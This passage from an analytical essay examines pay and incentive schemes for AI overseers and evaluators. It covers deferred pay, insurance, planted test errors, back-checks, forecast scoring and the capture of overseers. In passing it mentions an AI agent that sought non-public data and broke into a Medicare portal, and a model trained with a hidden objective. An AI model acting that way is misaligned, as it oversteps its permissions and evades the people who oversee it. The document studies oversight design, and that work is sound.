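| 1% of the shares | 10 | 11 | 0 | 10.78 | Approve |
| Debt-like claim of 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 39.2 | Block |
| Both | 50 | 51 | 0 | 49.98 | Block |
| 40, released after ten years without failure | 40 | 40 | 0 | 39.2 | Block |

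An overseer holding the debt-like claim makes the right decision here, but would block almost any launch with some chance of bankruptcy. Adding shares makes the overseer somewhat more willing to take risks. But once a disaster has ruined the company, the value of the shares and debt doesn't depend on how bad the disaster is. If the harm were 2,000 instead of 10,000, society would gain 58 from the launch, yet every number in the table would stay the same. Whoever chooses the mix therefore has to estimate the possible harm in advance.

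A sum released after ten years without failure works like debt in this example, but it doesn't depend on the company's finances. The overseer can lose it over serious harm to the public even if the company is rich enough to survive easily, and can keep it if the company goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons. However, someone has to define "failure" in advance and rule on disputed cases, whereas a debt claim follows a market price.

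### Pay for findings and pay for outcomes

Evaluators' standards forbid pay that depends on what the evaluator finds, and California's SB 813 has a similar rule for its verifiers. A fee that doubles for a clean report gives the evaluator a reason to write one even if the tests found problems. Pay that depends on later outcomes is different in principle, because the evaluator can't earn it just by writing a particular report. An evaluator who approves a dangerous model to please the developer puts their own money at risk.

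An overseer's report can affect whether a model launches, and a model that never launches can't fail. Paying overseers based on long-run outcomes therefore encourages them to be too cautious, just as penalties for missed failures do.

One way to correct this would be to pay slightly less for a blocked launch than for a safe one. Suppose that, ten years after the decision, the evaluator receives 100 for approving a launch that stayed safe, 99 for blocking one, and nothing if there was a disaster. An evaluator who puts the chance of disaster at 2% expects 98 from approving, so they block. At 0.5% they expect 99.5, so they approve. They switch at 1%, which is almost exactly the point at which the launch in the example becomes worthwhile for society. But the evaluator can earn 1 more by approving than by blocking, so a strict ban on pay that depends on findings might rule the scheme out.

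Like a heavy penalty, outcome pay gives evaluators a reason to hide old mistakes, at least until the payment date. The principal could reduce this by letting evaluators keep most of the money if they report their own mistakes.

### Paying bank examiners like lenders

The idea of paying inspectors partly in debt comes from banking. Tung and Henderson (2012), in *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance*, argue that American bank examiners knew about many of the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis but had too little reason to act on them. Examiners spent over 100,000 hours inspecting Washington Mutual in the three years before it collapsed, which was the largest American bank failure up to that time. They found weaknesses and recommended changes, but rated the bank "fundamentally sound" until six days before the collapse.

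Examiners earn fixed salaries that depend mainly on seniority, and they are hard to dismiss. Tung and Henderson see some value in this because it protects examiners from political pressure. But it also means examiners gain little by forcing a bank to change. They have formally done their job well once they write an accurate report, and following it up means a fight with the bank and perhaps with superiors who would rather avoid one.

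Tung and Henderson would give examiners regular awards of "phantom" securities, which are cash payments that track the price of a bank's securities. Examiners would never own the securities themselves, which addresses concerns about insider trading and government ownership of banks. Most of each award would track either the bank's subordinated debt, which it repays only after its other debts, or the price of insurance against its default. Both are sensitive to the risk of bankruptcy. A smaller part would track the share price, so that examiners don't stifle useful lending. The awards would also compare the bank with its peers, to filter out market-wide movements.

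Each award would pay out after three to five years. Examiners would receive new awards regularly, so they would always have several yet to pay out and would gain little from pushing up the price for a few weeks.

A separate bonus would reward examiners for closing a failing bank at the right time. Examiners tend to wait too long, partly because a closure draws attention to their own earlier mistakes. The less the closure cost the government's deposit insurance fund, the larger the bonus would be. The bonus is hard to calculate because nobody can observe what the losses would have been on another date, but Tung and Henderson think agencies could estimate them from past failures. An AI regulator with the power to withdraw a model from use would face much the same timing problem, with far fewer past cases to learn from.

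Tung and Henderson discuss two objections. The first is that money might crowd out the sense of public duty that draws people to the job. They accept that experiments have found this effect but don't think it is universal, and they point out that public spirit was not enough before 2008. The second is that a bank's executives influence the price of its securities far more than any examiner does. They reply that this matters little at a well-run bank, where examiners have a minor role, and that examiners would have a personal reason to step in when a bank takes excessive risks and its debt loses value.

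Rasmusen (2011), an economist who commented on a draft, thinks the plan may target the wrong people. Around 2006, federal regulators issued mild guidance against excessive property lending but backed down after thousands of complaints from the industry. If examiners were only following their agency's policy, paying them differently would change nothing. The agency that supervised Washington Mutual also got 12% to 15% of its fee income from the bank between 2003 and 2008, so it had a reason to be lenient. Rasmusen suggests a much cheaper reform, publishing the names of the last few examination teams whenever a bank fails, along with the later promotions of the chief examiners.

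Phantom debt remains untested, but American regulators have tried simpler forms of performance pay. *Escaping Pay for Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) studies nine financial agencies that replaced largely automatic raises with merit-based ones between 1981 and 2006. Staff who stayed became 62% to 68% more likely to contribute to a new regulatory document, compared with the average. But departures rose by 43% to 57%, especially where staff had less reason to trust the evaluations. Those who left earned 53% more in their first private-sector jobs than comparable staff who left other agencies.

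More documents don't necessarily mean better oversight, and a merit raise depends on a manager's opinion rather than on a bank's survival. Still, the departures suggest that AI regulators could lose staff too, since developers want their skills. Deferred pay that staff forfeit on leaving could discourage departures, but it would no longer motivate those who leave anyway. If failures surface late, it is probably better to let overseers stay eligible for their deferred pay after they change jobs.

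Phantom debt would also be hard to copy in AI. It requires traded debt whose price reflects the risk that the overseer can influence. A large technology company with many other businesses may be able to pay for a serious AI accident with little danger of default, in which case its debt would hardly lose value.

### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer has the kind of stake that deferred pay tries to create, because it loses money when the failure happens. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. Koivula and Tlaie recount how more than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection firms. Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, it had to pay for the explosions it failed to prevent. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, lost money over PIP's implants only where courts held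 it liable.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying something similar for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reports that it launched with $15 million from investors who include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to a promotional profile, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, AIUC has developed a safety standard, offers independent audits and test attacks to check agents against the standard, and ties its insurance to the results. In February 2026, it issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements.

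Traditional insurers back the policy, so AIUC's incentives depend on how much of each loss it pays itself. If it earned a commission on every policy while other insurers paid the claims, it would have the same reason to be lenient as any certifier who wants more clients. Those insurers would then need to check AIUC's audits.

Many other insurers are moving away from AI risks. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One removes a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI is broad and, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create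 content or responses, such as text, images or code.

The exclusions are optional, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use them. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect for it. This may be temporary. The law firm Fenwick compares the exclusions to those for cyber risk, which insurers first removed from general policies and later covered separately. Insurers that sold separate AI cover would have a strong reason to find out how safe each system is.

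The largest risks will be harder to insure. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that pass credible outside assessments, but they point out that AI failures, unlike car accidents, could be global. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC agrees that the risks of AI include dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour. If thousands of clients use the same flawed model, they may all make claims at once.

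Most business insurance also runs for one year at a time, so an insurer may not have to pay for a flaw it missed if the failure surfaces late. Suppose an insurer inspects a model in 2026 and misses a flaw. If the model leaks data that year but nobody notices until 2028, an "occurrence" policy from 2026 still pays, because it covers harm that happened while it was in force. A "claims-made" policy generally covers only claims that arrive during its term, so the 2026 insurer may owe nothing. If the flaw does no harm until 2028, neither type of 2026 policy pays, and the loss falls on whoever insures the company by then.

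If flaws first cause harm at the rate assumed in the bonus table, an insurer that covers only the first year bears the loss from 20% of the flaws it misses, while one that covers five years bears the loss from 67%. An insurer that expects to renew the policy has more reason to look for flaws that surface late, but it can also drop the coverage once the danger becomes clear. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes a hypothetical marketing firm that is sued over AI-written advertising and then discovers that its insurer added an exclusion at the last renewal.

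The advantage of annual premiums is that an insurer can quickly charge more when a client becomes careless. They should work well for frequent, visible errors, such as a customer-service agent that invents refunds. For flaws that surface late, the principal would need to require several years of cover from the insurer that did the inspection.

### The record of bankers' bonuses

Banks have the longest experience with compulsory deferral of pay. After the 2008 crisis, many governments required banks to hold back part of bankers' bonuses. British rules cover "material risk-takers", whose work can seriously affect a bank's safety. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that Barclays alone had 1,746 of them. The group includes chief risk officers, whose work resembles an overseer's, but the evidence is about bankers in general.

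In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority shortened the wait for deferred bonuses. Their policy statement, *PS21/25* (2025), sets a minimum of four years for all material risk-takers. Some senior managers previously had to wait at least seven years, or up to eight including an extra period when they could not sell the shares they received.

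The regulators wanted British banks to be more competitive, but they also considered how long bad decisions take to surface. In the PRA's analysis, 70% of bad outcomes surfaced within four years, and less than half within three. The 70% may be too high, since some recent decisions will have consequences nobody has discovered yet.

Banks may also pay out the deferred part gradually, starting in the first year. A bank that awards a £500,000 bonus has to defer at least 40%, or £200,000. If it pays this in four equal yearly instalments, only £50,000 is still unpaid after three years, when more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to surface. The bank can freeze the unpaid £50,000 during an investigation, but it would have to claw back what it has already paid.

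Deferring bonuses for longer seems to make staff more expensive. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) examines six large British banks around 2016, when regulators raised the minimum wait from about three years to five or seven for some senior staff. Those people's total pay rose more than their colleagues', as theory predicts if they wanted compensation for waiting. Banks had deferred a small share of these people's bonuses beyond the legal minimum, and that share fell by almost half. The affected staff were more senior, and other rules changed in the same year, so deferral may not explain all of this.

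It is less clear whether deferral makes banks safer. Sakalauskaite and Harris cite a study by Kleymenova and Tuna, who found that British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after pay rules arrived. But those rules included other measures besides deferral, so the study can't isolate its effect. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which the threat of losing a deferred bonus could curb excessive risk-taking. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) estimates that deferral and clawback reduce risk-taking less than a cap on bonuses does. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) says that no empirical evidence shows that limits on pay are either necessary or sufficient to control bank risk.

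Hoffmann and colleagues explain why laws that delay bankers' bonuses can fail to reduce risk. Shareholders write bankers' contracts, and if they expect a government bailout after a disaster, they want their staff to take large risks. Delaying bonuses doesn't change what shareholders want, and they can respond by changing salaries or the size of the bonus. In the model, moderate delays reliably reduce risk only when bankers have lucrative offers elsewhere, while very long delays always backfire. Hoffmann and colleagues would first require shareholders to put more of their own money at risk, so that they want prudent staff.

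An AI developer that wants lenient internal reviewers could get around a rule that defers part of their pay by raising their salaries and shrinking the deferred part. This objection is much weaker when a public fund hires the overseers, writes the contract itself, and wants the failures found.

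## Whether oversight can be judged before a failure surfaces

Bonds, long deferrals and multi-year insurance are ways to deal with the delay before failures surface. They would matter much less if a principal could tell within days whether a check was careful, because a modest, prompt reward would then be enough. Supporters of early grading think this is often possible. Those who prefer to give overseers a long-run stake doubt it, because an early test can only cover errors that people already know how to test for.

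The most obvious early test is whether the overseer's answers are correct, but it works less and less well as AI improves.

### Paying for correct answers

A reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time if the AI errs in one task in ten, and 99.9% of the time if it errs in one in a thousand. As the AI improves, careful review adds less to the reviewer's accuracy, so the principal must pay more to make it worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school analysed this problem in 2025 and called it the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational company may respond by delaying a better AI, dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps its reviewers alert.

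*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to many other ways of paying for accuracy. In the paper's model, an AI assistant proposes an answer to each task and is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the principal can't see. A reviewer who makes no effort submits the AI's answer.

In a simple case, effort e catches an error with probability e and costs the reviewer e²/2. Suppose the principal pays R for every correct final answer. The reviewer's expected gain per task is

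R × [1 − p × (1 − e)] − e²/2

Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate R × p and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the reviewer chooses e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.5 from a reviewer whose AI errs in 1% of tasks, the principal must set R at 50. Final answers are then correct 99.5% of the time, so the principal pays an average of 49.75 per task for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125. Nearly all of that pay is for answers the AI got right without help.

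Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that rises in proportion to the number of correct answers must cost at least C ÷ p on average, where C depends on the effort the principal wants. Checking only a random sample of answers doesn't reduce this cost, because the payment for each checked answer has to rise to make up for the unchecked ones.

The lower bound on cost is weaker for more complicated formulas, such as a bonus for a nearly perfect month. If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the average cost is at least C × log(1 ÷ p). When the error rate p falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1 ÷ p grows a hundredfold, but its logarithm only doubles. The cost still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

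However, the proof requires a single pay formula to work at every error rate, and it assumes that each extra bit of effort brings the reviewer a smaller net gain than the last. A principal who knows the error rate can sometimes do much better. Suppose the error rate p is exactly 1% and a reviewer handles 10,000 tasks. Skimming leaves about 100 errors, and an effort of 0.5 leaves about 50. By a rough calculation, paying the reviewer a lump sum of 2,000 if no more than 60 errors remain would produce an effort of about 0.5, at a cost of 0.20 per task.

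However, the principal has to count the errors in the whole batch, which means redoing the reviewer's work. The formula also fails when the AI improves. If the next version errs in only 0.5% of tasks, a reviewer who skims leaves about 50 errors and still collects the lump sum.

Yin and colleagues show that their bound also applies when the principal gives two reviewers the same task and pays them for agreeing, a scheme that seems to avoid the need to find the right answers. The bound applies because agreement depends only on whether a reviewer's answer is correct and on what the other reviewer happens to do.

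In the simple case, paying two reviewers for agreement can work badly, because the safest way for them to agree is for both to copy the AI. When the AI is right, they agree however little effort they make. When it is wrong, a reviewer who catches the error agrees with the other only if the other catches it too. If the other reviewer catches exactly half of all errors, taking care doesn't change the first reviewer's chance of agreeing, so it earns them nothing. If the other catches fewer than half, taking care lowers the first reviewer's expected pay.

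Bounties avoid the paradox because they pay only for errors that the reviewer catches. A bounty of 50 per error also produces an effort of 0.5 when the error rate p is 1%, but the principal pays it in only 0.5% of tasks, at an average cost of 0.25 per task. However, payments become rarer and larger as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty must be 500 to produce the same effort, and the reviewer earns it about once in 2,000 tasks.

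It also helps if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose all its errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, and the reviewer can recognise those tasks. The error rate there is 10%, so paying 5 per correct answer is enough, and the reviewer can ignore the other tasks. The average cost falls from 49.75 to less than 0.50 per task. The Wharton summary therefore recommends AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable. But it also describes modern AI tools as failing rarely and unpredictably, and failures that surface late are probably among the hardest to predict.

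### Planting errors in the reviewer's work

Yin and colleagues propose that, in a small share of tasks, the principal show the reviewer a deliberately wrong AI answer and pay a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. They call these "sentinel" tasks. An ordinary test question with a known answer would not be enough, because the AI would usually get it right and a reviewer who copied the AI would pass.

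If the principal plants errors in a share s of tasks and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects, the reviewer in the simple case chooses effort e = s × b, which no longer depends on the AI's real error rate. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5. The reviewer then corrects half of the planted errors, so the principal pays an average bonus of 5% × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 per task.

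| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct answer | Average cost of paying for accuracy | Average cost of bonuses for planted tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

The last column leaves out base pay and the cost of preparing the tests. The bonuses cost no more than the bounty did at a 1% error rate, but the reviewer earns a bonus about once in 40 tasks, and nobody has to argue about whether the error was real.

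Planted tests also remove the effects of poor tracing and long waits, because the principal knows at once who missed the error. In the earlier example of a $2,000 check, planting errors in 5% of cases cuts the sum an overseer must have at stake from about $680,000 to $80,000.

The method depends on reviewers not recognising the tests. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make them. The principal can alter a correct AI answer, which is easy but may produce errors that look odd, or reuse the AI's past mistakes that people have since corrected. These mistakes look natural, but the principal needs a stock of them.

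Reviewers who recognize some of the planted tests have less incentive to work on the remaining tasks, but they still have some. Their effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking task is a test. If spotting obvious fakes lowers a reviewer's estimate of that chance from 5% to 4%, effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.4. It falls to zero only if the reviewer can spot every planted test before doing any work.

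Yin and colleagues tested the scheme by simulation. In a task estimating how many Americans approved of the candidates' messages after the 2020 election, planted tests and a better choice of which answers to send for review together cut the cost of an equally precise estimate by about 80%. In a task using protein data, they cut it by about 70%. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded to bonuses only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the principal expected. But these reviewers were equations that followed the model's assumptions, so the savings are weak evidence of how people would behave.

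### Who will monitor the monitor?

Planted tests are much older than AI, and *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) gives a general theory of them. In the 2010 version, Rahman introduces the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or extra for reporting a match, he can make that report without counting. If she pays the same either way, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

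In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob must count the till to know which answer will earn his wage.

The amounts have to differ because, if Ann takes money on 5% of nights and pays the same wage every night, Bob can always report a match and lose only 5% of his pay. Suppose Bob would need to be paid 1 to make counting worth the effort. By Rahman's formula for a similar case, Ann should pay about 1.05 for a correct report of a match and 20 for a correct report of a mismatch. If Bob always gives the same answer, he earns 1 on average, whichever he picks. If he counts, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the effort. Counting is then exactly as good for him as guessing, and slightly higher wages make it better.

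This contract also discourages false alarms. The sentinel scheme doesn't need to, because its reviewers have to supply the right answer and can't just raise a flag. Many AI overseers give yes-or-no verdicts, so paying them only for the planted errors they flag would encourage them to flag everything. They also need a reward for clearing sound cases.

The contract has a drawback when real errors occur. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting it. He will still report it as long as Ann's tests are much more common than theft, but the contract penalizes him for the discovery she wants. A principal who uses this contract for AI oversight should therefore investigate every unexpected report and pay for those that turn out to be right.

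Rahman also warns about collusion, since the scheme fails if the person who stages the violation tells the monitor about it. That person also can't be the one who pays the monitor, because they would save money by not staging the violation. An AI developer that both planted the flaws and paid the evaluator's bonuses would have much the same temptation. An independent fund could do both jobs, but it would probably need the developer's help to plant a flaw inside a new model, and the developer could then warn an evaluator it liked.

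The more general result in Rahman's paper is that shortcuts no staged violation can reveal are harmless in the model. If a shortcut produces the same reports as proper monitoring whatever the worker does, it also catches everything that proper monitoring would catch. This is reassuring for tills, where Ann can imitate any theft, but much less so for AI, because the argument assumes that the principal can stage every violation that matters.

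### What reviewers do for a bonus

Experiments suggest that bonuses paid promptly change behaviour more easily than they improve results. For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) recruited 307 people online to judge from photographs whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. The participants worked without AI, but labels like theirs are often used to train and test it. Some participants could earn £3 on top of their base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers of theirs were right.

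People with the bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for those without it, and spent 27% longer on each image. Instructions affected accuracy much more. People given detailed rules, such as a requirement that ramps have a handrail, were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for people told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The bonus made a statistically clear difference only among people with the detailed rules.

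The formula may partly explain why the bonus had a weak effect. Someone who is right 78% of the time has about a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten, and someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 68% chance, so improving by that much raised the expected bonus by only about 18 pence. Still, telling overseers exactly what counts as an error may be a better investment than paying them more, at least for errors that somebody can describe.

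*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an even weaker effect for people who rated material with and without an AI's help. A bonus for accuracy did not raise their overall accuracy or stop them from relying too much on the AI, although it seemed to help with harder examples.

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tried paying people for independent work. They gave 180 Americans five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and could either accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves and the AI was unsure.

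| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but many who chose to solve an image themselves then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some had probably looked and agreed, while others admitted they did it for the money. A principal who pays for signs of effort, such as time spent or boxes ticked, can expect overseers to produce those signs whether or not they make the effort.

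The effects on accuracy are much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant after weighting some participants more than others. But the overall differences between groups of 60 people were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for an ordinary test to distinguish from chance. The targeted bonus did best on images that people usually identify better than the AI does, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. This result fits the idea of paying for attention where the AI is weak, but that idea needs testing in a larger experiment.

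None of these experiments paid people for catching planted AI errors. Holstein and colleagues note that bonuses like theirs are harder to use when outcomes become visible only after a long delay.

### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has used planted tests for decades. Screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe software that adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of real bags. Many countries require airports to use it. The added images keep screeners alert and let airports identify, without waiting for an attack, those who miss too many threats.

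Airports need such software partly because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers all show this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in baggage checks and cancer screening at well below 1%.

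This strengthens the case for planted tests in one way, since they make errors less rare as well as giving reviewers a reason to look (the model by Yin and colleagues includes only the second effect). It also means that money alone may not be enough. In the laboratory study *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared affected their performance more than the reward did.

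Making targets more common doesn't always work either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised the detection of rare targets gave people short bursts in which targets were common and told them how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted cases was no better at finding targets than having two people screen every image. A principal who can afford only one of these measures might do just as well to hire a second reviewer.

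Good results on planted images also don't guarantee good results against a real attacker. Rahman notes that the American airport security agency was testing its screeners with images of bombs by 2004. Yet in 2015, undercover investigators got banned items past American checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so the results can't be blamed on the software alone. But the investigators could hide items in ways that the stored images did not include.

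### Errors that nobody can plant

Planted tests measure how well overseers catch the kinds of error someone has thought to plant. If their pay depends on these tests, overseers will probably concentrate on those errors and spend less time on everything else. Holstein and colleagues mention this as a familiar workplace problem, where people with several duties favour the one that earns the bonus.

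Missing information is easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The reviewers were machines, so this is not evidence about human motivation, but human overseers also have to notice what is absent, such as a safety test that nobody ran. Litvak adds that nobody knows how well the planted errors match those in real papers, a problem for any set of planted tests.

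A principal can fairly easily test reviewers of single AI outputs, such as medical reports or computer code, by planting errors, but must then remove any that the reviewers miss. Testing evaluators of whole models is harder because planting each flaw is a research project. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth had less access to the model and its training data than the others, so its failure probably doesn't indicate carelessness. A principal who graded evaluators this way would have to give them all the same access, and could run only a few such tests a year.

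Some failures look easy to plant as tests only after they have happened. One example is the accidental internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. A principal could have deliberately opened a harmless connection to see whether anyone noticed. But a principal who had thought of that test would probably have just checked whether the exercises had internet access.

Other failures may be impossible to plant. A model might cause harm only after years of use, or through interactions with other AI systems that don't exist yet. Planted tests can show whether an evaluator is alert and follows up on odd results, which may partly predict how they would handle an unfamiliar danger. But that is an assumption, and the experience at American checkpoints is a reason to doubt it. For these failures, having money at stake for years still gives an overseer a motive that early tests can't.

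### Other work a principal can grade early

The number of faults an overseer reports is available immediately, but it can be a misleading measure of oversight. Buechel and Muehlheusser explain in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that few detections may mean that people behave well or that the monitor hardly looks. An evaluator who reports no serious faults in ten models may have tested ten safe models or barely tested ten dangerous ones.

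Back-checks, like those Duflo and colleagues used on pollution auditors in Gujarat, can help separate the two. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a version for AI auditors that would also suit human ones. A judge checks every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the answers the auditor lets through, and the auditor doesn't know which of those will be checked. An auditor who never flags anything can't hide errors for long, because some will still reach the judge.

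Unlike planted tests, back-checks use real cases, so the second inspector may find a kind of fault that nobody had imagined. But real faults are rare, and the second inspector may miss the same kinds of fault as the first.

Near misses are more common than disasters and usually come earlier. For example, the OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data before it broke into the Medicare portal. A principal can grade overseers on how quickly they report near misses and how well they investigate them.

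The count of near misses has the same ambiguity as the count of faults. Overseers will stop reporting near misses if the principal rewards low numbers, and will send in trivial ones if it pays for each report. American aviation reduces this problem by offering protection instead of money. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The principal could offer AI overseers similar protection for reporting their own mistakes.

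A principal can also ask overseers for forecasts and score those forecasts. An evaluator might give the probability that users will get around a model's safeguards within 90 days of release, or that a second team will find a severe flaw. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

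This rule rewards honest estimates. An evaluator who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying so, and claiming to be 90% sure would worsen the expected score to 0.25. The rule also discourages vague warnings, because an evaluator who puts every danger at 50% always scores 0.25.

However, forecasts of rare events do little to motivate careful work. Suppose careful testing costs $2,000 and identifies with certainty half of the cases where the event will happen. An evaluator who skips the testing can only forecast the average rate every time.

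| Chance of the event | Average score without testing | Average score with testing | Reward needed per full point of improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.089 | $28,000 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | $406,000 |

The principal should therefore ask for predictions about events that happen fairly often and soon, such as minor breaches of a safeguard, rather than about catastrophes. However, skill at predicting minor breaches may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

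Scoring forecasts can also penalize useful warnings, a problem that planted tests don't have. If an evaluator warns that a flaw will probably cause harm and the developer fixes it, the harm never happens and the forecast scores badly. An evaluator who cared only about the score would keep quiet about the flaw until the harm occurred. It is safer to ask evaluators to forecast what a second team will find in the same version of the model within a month, before the developer has changed anything. The result then depends on how carefully the second team looks, so that team needs its own reasons to be thorough.

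## How money and future jobs bend an overseer's judgement

Planted tests and back-checks expose overseers who don't look for faults. They are less useful against an overseer who looks, finds a serious fault and then plays it down, because that overseer's records will look thorough. The usual motive is something the company can offer, such as another contract or a well-paid job.

### The price of silence

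In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole models a firm with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows how productive he could be and earns extra as long as the owner doesn't. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which he can hide but can't forge. If exposure would cost the worker 100, he will pay the supervisor up to 100 to hide the proof, so the owner has to offer a reward of at least 100 for revealing it. The owner can also reduce the amount the worker would lose from exposure, so that he would pay less to prevent it. In AI, a developer would pay an overseer less for silence if a critical report led to a quick fix instead of a long delay.

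Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, account for the fact that a favour may cost a company more than it is worth to the inspector, since the company can rarely hand over cash and must offer something like a job or a contract instead. If a benefit worth 1 to the inspector costs the company 4, a company with 100 at stake can offer a benefit worth at most 25, so a reward of 25 keeps the inspector honest. Anything that makes favours harder to deliver therefore reduces the reward the principal must pay for honesty.

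Late failures add a complication. For an overseer who has already found a fault, let B be the value of the company's favour, R the reward for reporting the fault and S the later penalty for hiding it. The overseer gains by staying silent if

B > R + a × d × S

As before, a is the chance that people trace the hidden fault to the overseer, and d is the discount for waiting. The chance that an error exists no longer matters, because the overseer has found one.

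Suppose an evaluator on a fixed fee (R = 0) believes that a lenient report would raise the chance of a job at the developer by 10 percentage points. That job would pay $1.8 million more over the years, in today's money, than the evaluator's other prospects, so the lenient report is worth $180,000 to the evaluator. If people trace half of all hidden faults after five years, a × d is 0.295, and the penalty must exceed about $610,000. With a ten-year wait, it must exceed $1 million.

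Delay favours capture here because the overseer would get the job soon but face the penalty much later. If the job were also delayed by five years, the overseer would discount both equally, and a penalty of $360,000 would be enough to deter capture.

In Tirole's model, the worker and supervisor agree on a price. Real overseers don't need a deal, because an evaluator can guess what a future employer would like to read. The evidence is also more open to interpretation than in the model. An evaluator can call a dangerous tendency "limited" without hiding any data, and years later nobody can prove that the mild wording was a favour.

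Some evaluators may not notice that they are being lenient. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students argue opposite sides of a lawsuit over a road accident. Each student also privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The two guesses differed by about $18,500 on average when students learned their side before reading the case, and by about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards. A penalty for hiding faults does little to influence someone who sincerely believes the lenient reading.

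### Fees and credit ratings

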